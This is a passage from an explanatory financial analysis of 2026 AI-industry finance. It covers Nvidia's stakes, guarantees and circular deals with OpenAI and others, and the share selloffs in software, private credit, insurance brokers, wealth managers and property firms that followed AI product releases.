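OpenAI also agreed to use 5 gigawatts of systems built on Nvidia's Rubin design, 3 for answering users and 2 for training new models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round* describes this as a term of Nvidia's investment. OpenAI's announcement includes both the investment and the chip agreement but doesn't make either conditional on the other. The September plan had been for twice as much capacity and more than three times as much money.

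Nvidia probably did not pay the $30 billion all at once. In the three months to 26 April it added a total of only $17.9 billion of stakes in private companies, according to figures in its July quarterly report.

Amazon, which rents computing power to OpenAI, also invested in the round, so two thirds of the $122 billion came from companies that sell OpenAI chips or the use of them. A SoftBank company later became OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. Suppliers know a lot about a customer's needs, and these suppliers risked a great deal of money. But they could also hope to get some of it back as sales, which gave them a reason to invest that ordinary shareholders lack.

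### What OpenAI promised to buy

OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion of Microsoft's order book at the end of 2025. It had promised Amazon $38 billion in November 2025 and added $100 billion over eight years in the February deal (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026)). Its commitments to Microsoft and Amazon total roughly $420 billion. OpenAI was also using Nvidia systems at Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI.

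These contracts connect OpenAI to Nvidia much more closely than a 3.5% stake does, because the cloud companies buy GPUs to fulfill them. Nvidia estimated in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a "meaningful" amount of its fiscal 2026 revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. It did not name the company or give a figure, but OpenAI describes itself in those words. If OpenAI could not pay for the computing power it rents, Nvidia would lose orders even from cloud companies that seem able to pay for them.

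Under its contract with Amazon, OpenAI will use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's custom chip. An AI developer that large can give a rival chip the users and software it needs to become a serious alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. This may also explain why Nvidia wanted a stake in OpenAI even while it could sell every GPU it made.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

Demand for OpenAI's products was strong. In February the company had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom over 50 million, or about one in 18, paid for a subscription. More than 9 million business users also paid.

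OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. At that rate it would lose $44 billion a year, and the $87 billion investors had promised that was not subject to Amazon's conditions would last about two years. This estimate is rough because an adjusted loss leaves out some costs and differs from the cash a company uses.

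Growth then seemed to stall. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Annualized revenue is normally the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so OpenAI was taking in a little over $4 billion a month. The company replied that it was "rapidly growing". Two flat months can easily be chance variation, but OpenAI signed its contracts assuming years of rapid growth. The additional Amazon contract alone costs an average of $12.5 billion a year, a quarter of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

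The flat $50 billion looked worse because newspapers had widely reported $70 billion in September. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models and OpenAI receives $20, OpenAI could report either $100 or $20 as revenue. It has $20 to spend either way, so the lower figure is better for judging whether it can pay its bills.

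Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, so the OpenAI figure to compare with its revenue is $70 billion. Huang had estimated Anthropic's yearly growth at tenfold, much faster than OpenAI's near-tripling in the year to the third quarter. Nvidia had invested in both companies.

In the third quarter, payments from customers covered about half of OpenAI's costs, which puts the company between the two columns of the imaginary chipmaker's table. Demand was real and large, but OpenAI could not have paid for its computing power without investors.

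### Nvidia's other stakes

Concern about circular deals had been growing since autumn 2025. In Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), the analyst Daniel Newman said investors were asking, "Is this demand real?" In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The two investments would cover at most half of that purchase, and Anthropic had to find the rest.

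On the evening of 26 February, after Nvidia's shares had fallen, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that the company had spent more than $70 billion in a year on shares of partners and customers. This looks like a large overestimate. It includes $40.6 billion of "marketable securities", but all the shares Nvidia held in public companies were worth only $17.7 billion at the end of that year, including gains. Most of the $40.6 billion must have gone into bonds, where Nvidia keeps its spare cash. Nvidia also invested $17.5 billion in private companies and funds, so it probably spent no more than about $35 billion on stakes in total.

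The spending then grew quickly. The table, in billions of dollars, uses the accounts Nvidia (2026) published in August and includes public and private companies.

| | |
|---|---|
| Stakes on 25 January 2026 | 40.0 |
| Purchases | +42.4 |
| Sales | −7.2 |
| Gains in value | +23.7 |
| **Stakes on 26 July 2026** | **98.9** |

The purchases used 57% of the cash that Nvidia's operations produced in those six months. The gains made up 17% of its pre-tax profit, so a fall in the value of AI companies would now reduce Nvidia's reported profit even if it sold just as many chips.

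If all of the $42.4 billion had come back to Nvidia as orders, it would have accounted for at most roughly 24% of the company's revenue in the half-year. The true share must be a good deal lower, because AI developers also spend money on salaries, electricity and their cloud companies' profits, and some of the businesses Nvidia invested in were not chip customers. Most of Nvidia's sales clearly did not depend on its own cash. The money could have accounted for a larger share of Nvidia's growth, since $42.4 billion is nearly half of the $87.0 billion increase in revenue from the same six months a year earlier.

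Nvidia was also giving some customers more time to pay. Those with good credit ratings could take between 90 days and a year when they were building large data centers. In July customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of sales, up from 51 days in January.

### Promises to pay later

Besides investing in its customers, Nvidia supported them with two large promises to pay if something went wrong. Such promises require no cash at first.

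Nvidia told smaller AI cloud companies that it would rent computing power from them if they could not find enough other tenants, which would mean renting back chips it had sold them. These agreements came to $36 billion in July. The cloud companies can rent the systems to anyone who offers a better price, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other tenants arrive. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of the rent those tenants pay.

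In August Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and electricity payments at a site in Pike County, Ohio, owned by SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The guarantees cover about 4.25 gigawatts of data centers in nine phases, and Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults. In return, the site will hold only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

The $105 billion in guarantees is close to the $100 billion that Nvidia once planned to invest, but the risks are very different. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and each guarantee starts only when its phase opens, the first in fiscal 2029. The maximum Nvidia could owe falls during each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. However, shares in OpenAI would let Nvidia profit from the company's success, whereas the only benefit of a guarantee to Nvidia is the chip sales it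 secures.

Any loss would also come at a bad time for Nvidia, because OpenAI is most likely to default when AI services are earning less than expected. Nvidia's other customers would then be cutting their orders and its stakes in customers would be losing value, while it would still owe its suppliers for parts. An investor who estimates each of these losses separately will underestimate the danger, because the same event could cause all of them.

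### The chips leased to xAI

Another way to finance chips is to put them in a separate company that borrows against them. *Michael Burry Raises Concerns Over GPU-Backed Securities and Financial Structures* (Miller, 2026) describes one such deal for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A new company, Valor, bought more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs for $5.4 billion. Nvidia put $1.9 billion into Valor, and the investment firm Apollo arranged about $3.5 billion of loans and sold them to its insurance company, Athene. An xAI subsidiary leases the chips for five years and pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes.

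Burry called the structure deceptive because Nvidia could record $5.4 billion of sales to a company it had partly funded. His criticism of the revenue is reasonable, since 35% of it was Nvidia's own money. Even so, Nvidia took little risk. At its usual margin, the chips cost about $1.35 billion to make, and Nvidia received $3.5 billion of other people's money for them. If its stake in Valor became worthless, it would still be more than $2 billion ahead.

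The lenders took more risk. Burry argued that the GPUs could be out of date within two years, long before the lease ends. That need not matter while xAI pays its rent, which it owes however old the chips are. But if xAI stopped paying, the lenders would be left with used GPUs, possibly while other failed projects were selling theirs. Burry also warned that the risk ultimately falls on retirees, because Athene sells annuities, which pay a regular income in retirement. But Athene owes that income whether or not xAI pays, so retirees would lose money only if the losses were big enough to threaten the insurer.

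Nvidia wanted outside lenders to provide far more of the financing for AI data centers. In August it listed plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for them over time, though the parties had not yet signed final agreements. If these firms lend their clients' money and judge the risks themselves, the financing is less circular than an investment by Nvidia. It also spreads the losses much more widely if AI services disappoint.

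### Nvidia grows more selective

Huang and Kress began to doubt some of the deals only about a month after Nvidia announced its financing program in July, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia had taken part in a record 129 venture deals over the past year, up from 49 in 2023. In August it reduced its commitment to the Ohio project after Kress became skeptical, and by the end of the month it had paused other deals. The $105 billion is probably what remained after the reduction, since Nvidia published that figure on 26 August and kept an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

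The Journal also reported that Huang had told his finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more memory and unfinished chips on order than it needed. If so, Nvidia had a worrying reason to finance smaller customers, because it needed buyers for systems that its strongest customers did not want. But its supply commitments rose by another $111 billion in the three months to October, so its managers can hardly have expected a lasting surplus.

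By October, Huang was talking as if chips were scarce again. At a conference in Berlin, he told the heads of AI cloud companies to make their customers pay in advance. He said they were charging too little and, according to people who heard him, added, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" Demand may have recovered, or he may have been bargaining.

Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, was more cautious in public. On Nvidia's results call on 17 November, she said the company would look very closely at whether the businesses it supported and their plans were sound, the Korean news site 아이뉴스24 reported. Nvidia added that its agreements with AI cloud companies take effect only if those companies raise the money for their equipment and get their data centers running, and that it could reduce or cancel some of the agreements.

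The totals did not yet show Nvidia pulling back much. Its agreements to rent from AI cloud companies had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion since the previous quarter, possibly because other tenants had taken the space. The most it could lose on guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, slightly more than its revenue for the quarter.

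## The fall in software shares, January and February 2026

Many owners of software shares feared that AI would do office work so well that businesses would need less software. Investors who worried about OpenAI's bills had the opposite fear, that AI would earn too little. The software shareholders had been selling since the autumn of 2025, and they sold faster after Anthropic released a set of add-ons for its Claude assistant on 30 January 2026.

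### Charging by the user

Most business software is now sold by subscription, known as software as a service (SaaS). The supplier runs the program on its own computers and typically charges by the seat, meaning a fee for each employee who uses it. Salesforce sells programs that help sales and service staff keep track of customers. It gets about 95% of its revenue from subscriptions and support, much of it charged by the seat, according to Lange (2026), in *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year*.

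A program is expensive to write but costs very little to provide to one more user, so a supplier's profit rises quickly when it adds seats and falls quickly when it loses them. Suppose a supplier sells 10,000 seats at $1,000 a year and has costs of $8 million, nearly all of them fixed. Its profit is $2 million. If AI agents let its customers do the same work with 20% fewer employees, its revenue falls from $10 million to $8 million and the profit disappears. The supplier would have to raise its price by 25% to restore the profit.

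*Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that this can happen even while the product is improving. That may be why investors sold good software companies along with weak ones.

The other danger is that customers build the software themselves. AI tools can write a program from a description in plain English, so a business might make a simple tool it would once have rented. Even if few customers do this, the supplier can suffer, because it may have to cut prices to keep them. In the example, a 20% discount for every customer would wipe out the profit, just as losing 20% of the seats would. AI also makes it cheaper for new companies to copy an existing product. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026), in *AI disruption in private credit*, argue that established suppliers may add AI to their products and keep their customers, but earn thinner margins because of added competition.

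### What Anthropic released

Claude Cowork is a program that lets users give Claude access to a folder on their computer and assign it tasks, such as sorting files or drafting reports. The January release added plug-ins, which bundle instructions, commands and connections to other software for a particular kind of job. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists 11 that the company's staff built and used, for work including sales, finance, marketing, customer support and law. Anyone could copy and edit them.

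The legal plug-in was for in-house lawyers. In mid-February it could compare contracts with a company's own rules and suggest changes, sort confidentiality agreements, help with privacy compliance and draft standard replies, according to *AI and the legal profession* (2026), a guide by the law firm Allens. In its instructions, *Legal Productivity Plugin*, Anthropic told users that the tool did not provide legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis before anyone relied on it.

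The plug-ins were a modest technical step. They consist of files that tell Claude how to do a job, and a patient user could already have typed much the same instructions. They were still a "research preview" for paying customers, and companies could not yet manage them centrally because each user's plug-ins were stored on that user's machine.

They were more alarming as a sign of what Anthropic planned to sell. Many legal technology companies build their products on models from Anthropic or its rivals, and Anthropic was now offering a similar product directly to their customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the release as a warning to any of these companies whose product was little more than a wrapper around another company's model.

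### The falls of early February

Anthropic released the plug-ins on a Friday, and the largest falls came the following Tuesday, 3 February. The table shows that day's share-price changes for some of the companies that fell most. The Thomson Reuters figure comes from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* and the others from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

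| Company | Main business | Change on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | −19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information, news | −16% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | −14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal, tax and medical information | about −13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | −11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | −10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | −9% |

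The widely quoted fall of nearly 18% for Thomson Reuters is a figure from before the market closed. In London, shares in the software company Sage, the credit-data company Experian and the educational publisher Pearson were among those that fell by between 6% and 12%.

Microsoft fell 2.9% and the S&P 500 0.84%. Nvidia lost 2.8%, so investors were not simply moving money from software into chips that day. On Wednesday RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell about another 3% and the selling spread to Asia, according to Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). Later in the month investors also sold shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers, property firms and freight companies.

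The plug-ins cannot explain the whole decline, because much of it came before them. Thomson Reuters was down 33% for the year when Reuters reported the 18% fall, so it must already have lost about 18% in 2026 before that Tuesday. It had also lost about 22% in 2025. The S&P 500's software and services index peaked on 28 October 2025, according to *Momentum, leveraged trading keep software stocks on roller coaster* (Carew and McGee, 2026). Its later figures imply that the index had fallen roughly 9% from that peak by the end of the year.

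The Associated Press reported that the main software fund (IGV) was still down 22% for the year on 26 February after a few days of recovery.

Estimates of the money lost vary widely, and some cannot be right as stated. The Law Gazette reports that Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology companies lost more than $285 billion in market value in five trading days. Even if their shares had fallen by a quarter, these companies would have needed a combined value of $1.1 trillion beforehand, almost a quarter of Nvidia's. The total probably covers a much wider group of software, data and financial companies. Including one very large company can also change such a total substantially, since Nvidia's 2.8% fall on 3 February alone came to more than $100 billion. Totals of $300 billion and $611 billion also circulated that month, but they are hard to interpret without a list of the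 companies and days they cover.

### Profits many years ahead

The better argument for these falls is that AI was improving so quickly that nobody could be confident about software profits in the 2030s. A tool for checking contracts would not justify them by itself. Jonathan McMullan of the investment firm Schroders told Reuters that investors had been paying a premium for software companies because their future revenue seemed predictable, and this premium was now shrinking.

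The effect of lower confidence is easy to calculate for profits that grow at a steady rate for ever. Their value today is

value = next year's profit / (discount rate − growth rate).

At a discount rate of 10%, a company that will earn 100 next year and increase its profit by 4% a year after that is worth 100/0.06 = 1,667. If investors cut their growth forecast to 1%, it is worth 100/0.09 = 1,111, a third less. But its profit in the fifth year would be only 11% lower (104 instead of 117), so good results in 2026 could not disprove the sellers' lower forecast.

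Investors had this kind of fear about Thomson Reuters. Morgan Stanley's analysts found that most of the investors they spoke to were "overwhelmingly bearish" because those investors doubted that the company's legal business could keep growing as fast. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* described the company's tools for automating lawyers' work as more at risk than its database of legal material. Those tools had become a major source of hoped-for growth.

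### The case against the fall

Ehsan argues that businesses will probably buy AI inside the programs they already use, because those programs hold their data, their records of past changes and the rules on who may see what. Existing suppliers can add AI to their current contracts, while a newcomer has to win a contract first. Anthropic's sales plug-in fits this view, because Anthropic suggests connecting it to a company's existing customer database, which may well be Salesforce.

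These switching costs protect a supplier much better against homemade software than against a fall in the number of users. A company can keep Salesforce for another ten years and still need fewer seats if one AI agent does the work of several salespeople. Customers can also bargain by threatening to leave. WSJ's *Private Markets' AI Panic* raised the possibility that cheaper AI tools would lead customers to cancel subscriptions despite the trouble of switching, or at least to demand lower fees.

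Liability is another reason to keep buying software. A business that writes its own payroll program has no supplier to complain to when it pays people the wrong amount, and Anthropic's warning left responsibility for legal conclusions with the user's lawyers. The argument is weaker for work that a professional has to check anyway, such as a contract that a lawyer must read, because the cheaper tool may be good enough.

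Software companies were also building their own AI products. Thomson Reuters expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in 2025 and again in 2026. Revenue from such products could make up for lost seats, though some of it would go to whichever AI developer supplied the model.

Huang had told CNBC that markets were wrong about software. He had an interest in calming the fear, since Nvidia needs businesses to welcome AI. But Anthropic's own plug-ins connect to existing software, which is some evidence that agents will use such software as well as compete with it.

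Salesforce's results lifted its shares on 26 February, but they could not show much about the new threat because the quarter ended on 31 January, the day after Anthropic released the plug-ins. Revenue was about $11.2 billion, judging from the growth rates the company published later. The enlarged share buyback showed that the managers either thought the shares were cheap or wanted investors to think so.

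### The lenders behind private software companies

Many software companies have no publicly traded shares. Investment firms own them and have often borrowed from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies in place of a bank. These funds liked lending to software companies because they had steady subscription income, high margins and little need for equipment. Their loans to subscription software companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19% of all direct loans, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (Bank for International Settlements, BIS Quarterly Review, 2026).

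The clearest evidence comes from business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized businesses and must publish their loans every quarter. They had lent about $115 billion to software companies, roughly a fifth of their lending. In the first week of February, a BDC run by Blue Owl was down 13% at one point, and BDCs run by Ares, KKR, Blackstone and others fell by 8% to 10% (Alternative Credit Investor, *Private credit firms take hit on exposure to software selloff*, 2026). Shares in the firms that manage such funds also fell (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

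A lender should lose less than a shareholder when a software company falls in value. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and owes $400 million. If its value falls by 30%, the owners' stake halves, from $600 million to $300 million, but the lender can still expect full repayment. If its value falls by 70%, the owners lose everything and the lender loses a quarter of its money.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, software shares fell by almost 30% and shares in business development companies (BDCs) by about 10%, according to the BIS Quarterly Review. The BDCs that had lent most to software companies did about 5 percentage points worse than those that had lent least, so the fear of AI probably explains only part of the fall in BDC shares.

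Even a 10% fall looks large next to the likely losses. If a tenth of the $115 billion went unpaid and the lenders recovered 60% of that, they would lose $4.6 billion, or 0.8% of the roughly $550 billion of assets that BDCs hold. If the lenders had borrowed half the money they lent, their shareholders would lose 1.7% of their equity. Investors must have feared many more defaults than that, or had other worries.

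Lee and Fu (2026) reported in *Direct lenders hit hard as credit market reels from war and AI* that shares in Apollo, Blackstone and Ares were down more than 25% for the year, and shares in Blue Owl more than 30%. They blamed the war in Iran and rising inflation as well as AI. Blue Owl had also abandoned a plan to merge two of its funds.

Avalos and colleagues found that borrowers were behind on less than 1% of software loans, a smaller share than for the BDCs' other loans. But the data end in December 2025, before the plug-ins existed. A company that loses customers can also take a long time to miss a payment, and some loans let the borrower add unpaid interest to the debt.

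But they also found that about three quarters of the software lending had gone to makers of general tools for productivity, automation and similar work, which AI can most easily replace. Lenders had not charged these companies higher interest for the risk. About 60% of the lending was to companies that had borrowed from seven or more BDCs, compared with under 10% in 2015, so one failure could hurt many funds at once.

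Investors in some funds can also ask for their money back. BDCs whose shares do not trade on an exchange hold about a quarter of the software loans, and they typically limit withdrawals to 5% of the fund each quarter. One large fund exceeded its limit for the first time in early 2026. If enough investors leave because they fear defaults, a fund may have to sell sound loans at a loss before any borrower has defaulted.

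### Software companies by late 2026

Software shares kept falling until April, when the S&P software index was more than 33% below its October 2025 peak. They then recovered, and the IGV fund rose 41% from 13 April to 12 October, which left it up 5% for the year.

Better profits were part of the reason. In August Carew and McGee reported that the index's second-quarter profits were on course to grow 24.4%, compared with the 16.4% analysts had expected at the start of July. That put profits about 7% above forecast. If investors had raised their forecasts for every later year by the same 7%, that would explain only about a sixth of the fund's gain. Most of the rest probably came from investors paying a higher multiple of those profits, as Ehsan also thought. Fast-growing funds that use borrowing or derivatives to double a share's daily moves may have exaggerated both the fall and the recovery.

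By late November, software and chip shares in the S&P 500 were both slightly down for the year, but software had fallen less, according to *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a *Financial Times* article in Arabic translation. Hedge funds' favorite bet in the spring was to hold extra chip shares and fewer software shares, which would have lost a little money over the year.

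The recovery was uneven. CrowdStrike had gained 72% and Palo Alto Networks 89%, because both sell protection against cyberattacks, which AI was making more common. Salesforce and Adobe were each down more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58%. In February many investors had treated software as a single industry that AI would damage, but by November they were choosing between companies.

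Thomson Reuters' business had held up well, with no sign yet of the slowdown that Morgan Stanley's clients had feared. According to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026), third-quarter revenue rose 10% to $1.83 billion, revenue from data and software for lawyers, tax experts and companies grew faster, and the company raised its forecast for the year's growth from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9%. Net profit fell from $423 million to $339 million (BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down from year ago* (2026)), although adjusted profit per share rose 13%.

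Thomson Reuters had also begun to work with Anthropic. In May Anthropic released 12 more legal plug-ins and let users connect Claude to other companies' products, including Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, CoCounsel (The Decoder's *Anthropic expands legal AI offerings with new Claude Cowork plugins*). Anthropic wrote in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) that legal professionals had become more engaged with Cowork than people in any other kind of office work. The link to CoCounsel brings Thomson Reuters new users, but if lawyers spend their day in Claude, Anthropic may be able to take a larger share of what they pay.

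Salesforce remained the hardest case to judge. On 2 December it reported quarterly revenue of $11.63 billion, up 13% and above the consensus of $11.47 billion, but it forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, slightly less than analysts wanted. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called its customers' seats "durable" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). The shares fell more than 10% that evening but closed only 4.9% lower the next day (Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble*).

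The slowdown is smaller than it looks. Informatica, a data company that Salesforce had bought within the previous year, contributed $470 million of the quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 8%, so the underlying business was already growing at roughly the forecast rate. Profit per share rose 13% even though net profit fell 2.5%, because Salesforce had about 14% fewer shares than a year earlier.

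Its AI products were growing but could not yet make up for a serious loss of seats. About 6% of the licenses for its main sales and service programs were for premium editions, which Lange reports cost 60% to 80% more. At that premium, the upgrades added roughly 4% to revenue from those programs, enough to offset the loss of about one seat in 25. If customers cut a fifth of their seats, more than a third of the remaining users would have to upgrade to keep revenue unchanged.

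In early December, Salesforce's shares traded at about $182.50, or about 11 times the profit per share that analysts expected for the coming year. Under the formula above, with a discount rate of 10%, that multiple implies growth of only 1% a year for ever. But the multiple appears to be based on adjusted profit, which is much higher than profit under standard accounting rules. Salesforce's unadjusted profit in its latest quarter was $2.47 a share. If it earned that much every quarter, the multiple would be about 18 and the implied growth between 4% and 5% a year.

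## Falls among insurance brokers, wealth managers, property firms and freight companies

In the second week of February 2026, investors sold shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers, property firms and freight companies, which have little to do with software. The press called this the "AI scare trade", meaning the selling of shares in any company that might lose business to AI. According to The Peak (2026), investors were already nervous because the previous week's selling of software shares had also hit financial and asset-management companies.

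| Day | Industry | Supposed trigger | Loss in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Insurance brokers | Insurance apps inside ChatGPT, from Insurify and Tuio | more than $20 billion |
| 10 February | Wealth managers | A tax-planning tool from Altruist | more than $20 billion |
| 11 February | Property services | Nothing in particular | about $12 billion at CBRE alone, over two days |
| 12 February | Freight and transport | A press release from Algorhythm Holdings | $17.4 billion |

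At a discount rate of 10%, $2 billion a year for ever is worth $20 billion today. Shareholders therefore sold shares in insurance brokers as if the industry had permanently lost $2 billion of yearly profit, and did the same with wealth managers the next day. None of the products in the table could have done that much damage by itself, so the falls make sense, if at all, as a guess that stronger products would follow.

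### Insurance brokers, 9 February

On Monday morning Insurify, an American online insurance agent, announced an app that worked inside ChatGPT. Drivers described themselves and their cars, and the app estimated what several insurers would charge. Insurify said customers still had to go to its website for final prices and to buy a policy. Tuio, a Spanish insurer, had a similar app for home insurance. It could outline a policy and estimate its price, according to Carrier Management (2026), but customers had to buy the policy on Tuio's website. Insurance Edge's *OpenAI Approves First AI App by an Insurer on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that customers would soon be able to buy in the chat too.

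*Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the broker Willis Towers Watson (WTW) closed 12% lower, its worst day since November 2008. Arthur J. Gallagher fell 9.9% and Aon 9.3%. The S&P 500 rose 0.5% that day, so a general market decline does not explain the falls. *The February 9 Fallacy* (Robinson, 2026) put the whole industry's loss at more than $20 billion.

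Insurify's app had been available since 3 February, the day of the largest falls in software shares. Investors did not react until the press release six days later.

The large brokers do little of the business that the app handles. A chemicals company pays a broker to work out what could go wrong at its plants, negotiate terms with several insurers and help with claims. Car insurance is standard enough that a driver can choose mostly by price. Gallagher told investors in March that it placed about $500 million of premiums for individuals and very small businesses, and that AI threatened about $200 million of this. In an interview with Divine in *Stock Shock*, Tracy Dolin-Benguigui of Wolfe Research put the exposure at about 1% of Gallagher's revenue. If Gallagher normally kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, losing all of that revenue without saving any costs would reduce its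 profit by 4%. Its shares fell by more than twice as much, although the estimate of the exposure is the company's own.

Raphaël Vullierme made the best case for selling the brokers' shares. He co-founded WaniWani, which supplied the technology behind Tuio's app, so he has a stake in the idea. He expected a business's AI agent to describe the business to an insurer's agent, and the two agents to arrange a custom policy without a human broker. He thought AI would be able to match buyers and insurers for any kind of risk within ten years. Unlike the car-insurance app, this would threaten the brokers' main source of income.

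Meyer Shields of Keefe, Bruyette & Woods (KBW) had heard similar predictions about the internet 30 years earlier. He estimated that insurers still sold only 7% or 8% of American home insurance directly to customers. That is good evidence that people don't like buying insurance from a website, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to AI agents, which can answer questions and give advice much as a human agent does.

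Other analysts also thought investors had gone too far. Ross Broadfoot of RBC Capital Markets said British comparison sites had long offered what Insurify was bringing to America. Even Insurify's co-chief executive, Giorgos Zacharia, said the fall was possibly an "overreaction" (Ross, 2026). The shares did not recover quickly. By Thursday's close, Gallagher was down 17.9% from the previous Friday, and WTW had recovered only slightly.

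### Wealth managers, 10 February

Altruist is a custodian, a company that holds investments for the clients of independent financial advisers. On Tuesday it added tax planning to Hazel, its AI program for advisers. The feature reads a client's tax returns, payslips, account statements and emails, and shows how a bonus or the sale of a house would change the tax bill. Altruist said in its announcement, *Hazel can now transform complex returns into personalized tax insights in minutes* (2026), that neither the company nor Hazel gives tax advice.

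Shares in Raymond James fell 8.85%, Charles Schwab 7.5% and Ameriprise 6.25%, according to Ponsi's *Can Charles Schwab Recover After Hazel AI Tool Sparks Bloodbath* (2026). dwealth.news' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) put the day's loss at more than $20 billion and called the news "kind of innocuous", because advisers had been able to buy similar tools for years. Some reporters misunderstood the product. ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026), for example, said it helped advisers create pay stubs and account statements, when it actually reads them.

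Clients typically pay an adviser a percentage of their savings every year to choose investments, plan for retirement and talk them out of selling in a panic. Hazel speeds up one slow part of that work. Altruist sells it to advisers, not to their clients, so it could help the advisers at Raymond James or LPL as easily as hurt them.

Schwab had more reason to worry, because it competes with Altruist to hold advisers' assets. But Altruist served only about 5,700 advisers, while Schwab and Fidelity held the vast majority of independent advisers' assets, according to iTiger's *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. Altruist also sold Hazel to firms that kept their clients' money elsewhere, so advisers could use it without leaving Schwab.

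Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence thought investors were worried about "efficiencies being competed away" (InvestmentNews, *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities*). Suppose an adviser has 100 clients who each pay $10,000 a year, and AI lets the adviser serve 150. At the old fee, revenue rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. But rivals can buy the same tool and compete for the same clients. If competition cuts fees by a third, the adviser's revenue falls back to $1 million, with 50 more clients to serve. The industry's total revenue falls by a third, because it has no more clients than before and each pays a third less.

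Clients rarely change advisers over a small difference in price, so fees would probably fall slowly. But the argument that fees would fall does not require AI to replace any advisers, and it is more convincing than the idea that a tax tool would replace them.

### Property firms, 11 and 12 February

No product launch preceded Wednesday's fall in real estate services stocks. CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle (JLL) each lost 12% and Cushman & Wakefield lost 14%, according to Freund and Bonilla Ramos's *Real estate services stocks sink in latest ‘AI scare trade’*. It was the worst day since 2020 for CBRE and Cushman. In Bloomberg's *Real Estate Services Stocks Sink in Latest ‘AI Scare Trade’*, the KBW analyst Jade Rahmani said investors were leaving "high-fee, labor-intensive business models".

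These companies find tenants and buyers for commercial buildings, negotiate the deals, manage the buildings and value them. AI can already help search listings and draft leases, but a broker who knows which tenants are about to move and can persuade a landlord to lower the rent is harder to replace. The largest firms were also using AI themselves and, according to Bisnow's *5 Major Brokerages' Stocks Plummet Amid Fears Of AI Impacts*, JLL, CBRE and Cushman had relied most heavily on their own AI platforms.

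The selling continued on Thursday, even though CBRE reported a 15% rise in quarterly profit, to $818 million, and forecast more growth. At one point its shares were 26% below Tuesday's close, according to Allwork.Space's *Commercial Real Estate Stocks Slide as AI Fears Hit Office Sector* (2026). The $12 billion loss appears to reflect that low point rather than the closing price.

Shares in office landlords fell as well, by as much as 6.7% on one index. Investors seem to have feared for office demand as well as for brokers' jobs, since cheaper brokers would not hurt landlords, who pay many of the brokers' commissions. Landlords would suffer if AI reduced the number of office workers, because their tenants would need less space. CBRE's chief executive, Bob Sulentic, said that any such drop in demand would be a "long-term trend to unfold". He was probably right about the timing, because office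 leases usually last for years, but share prices also depend on profits many years away.

### Freight companies, 12 February

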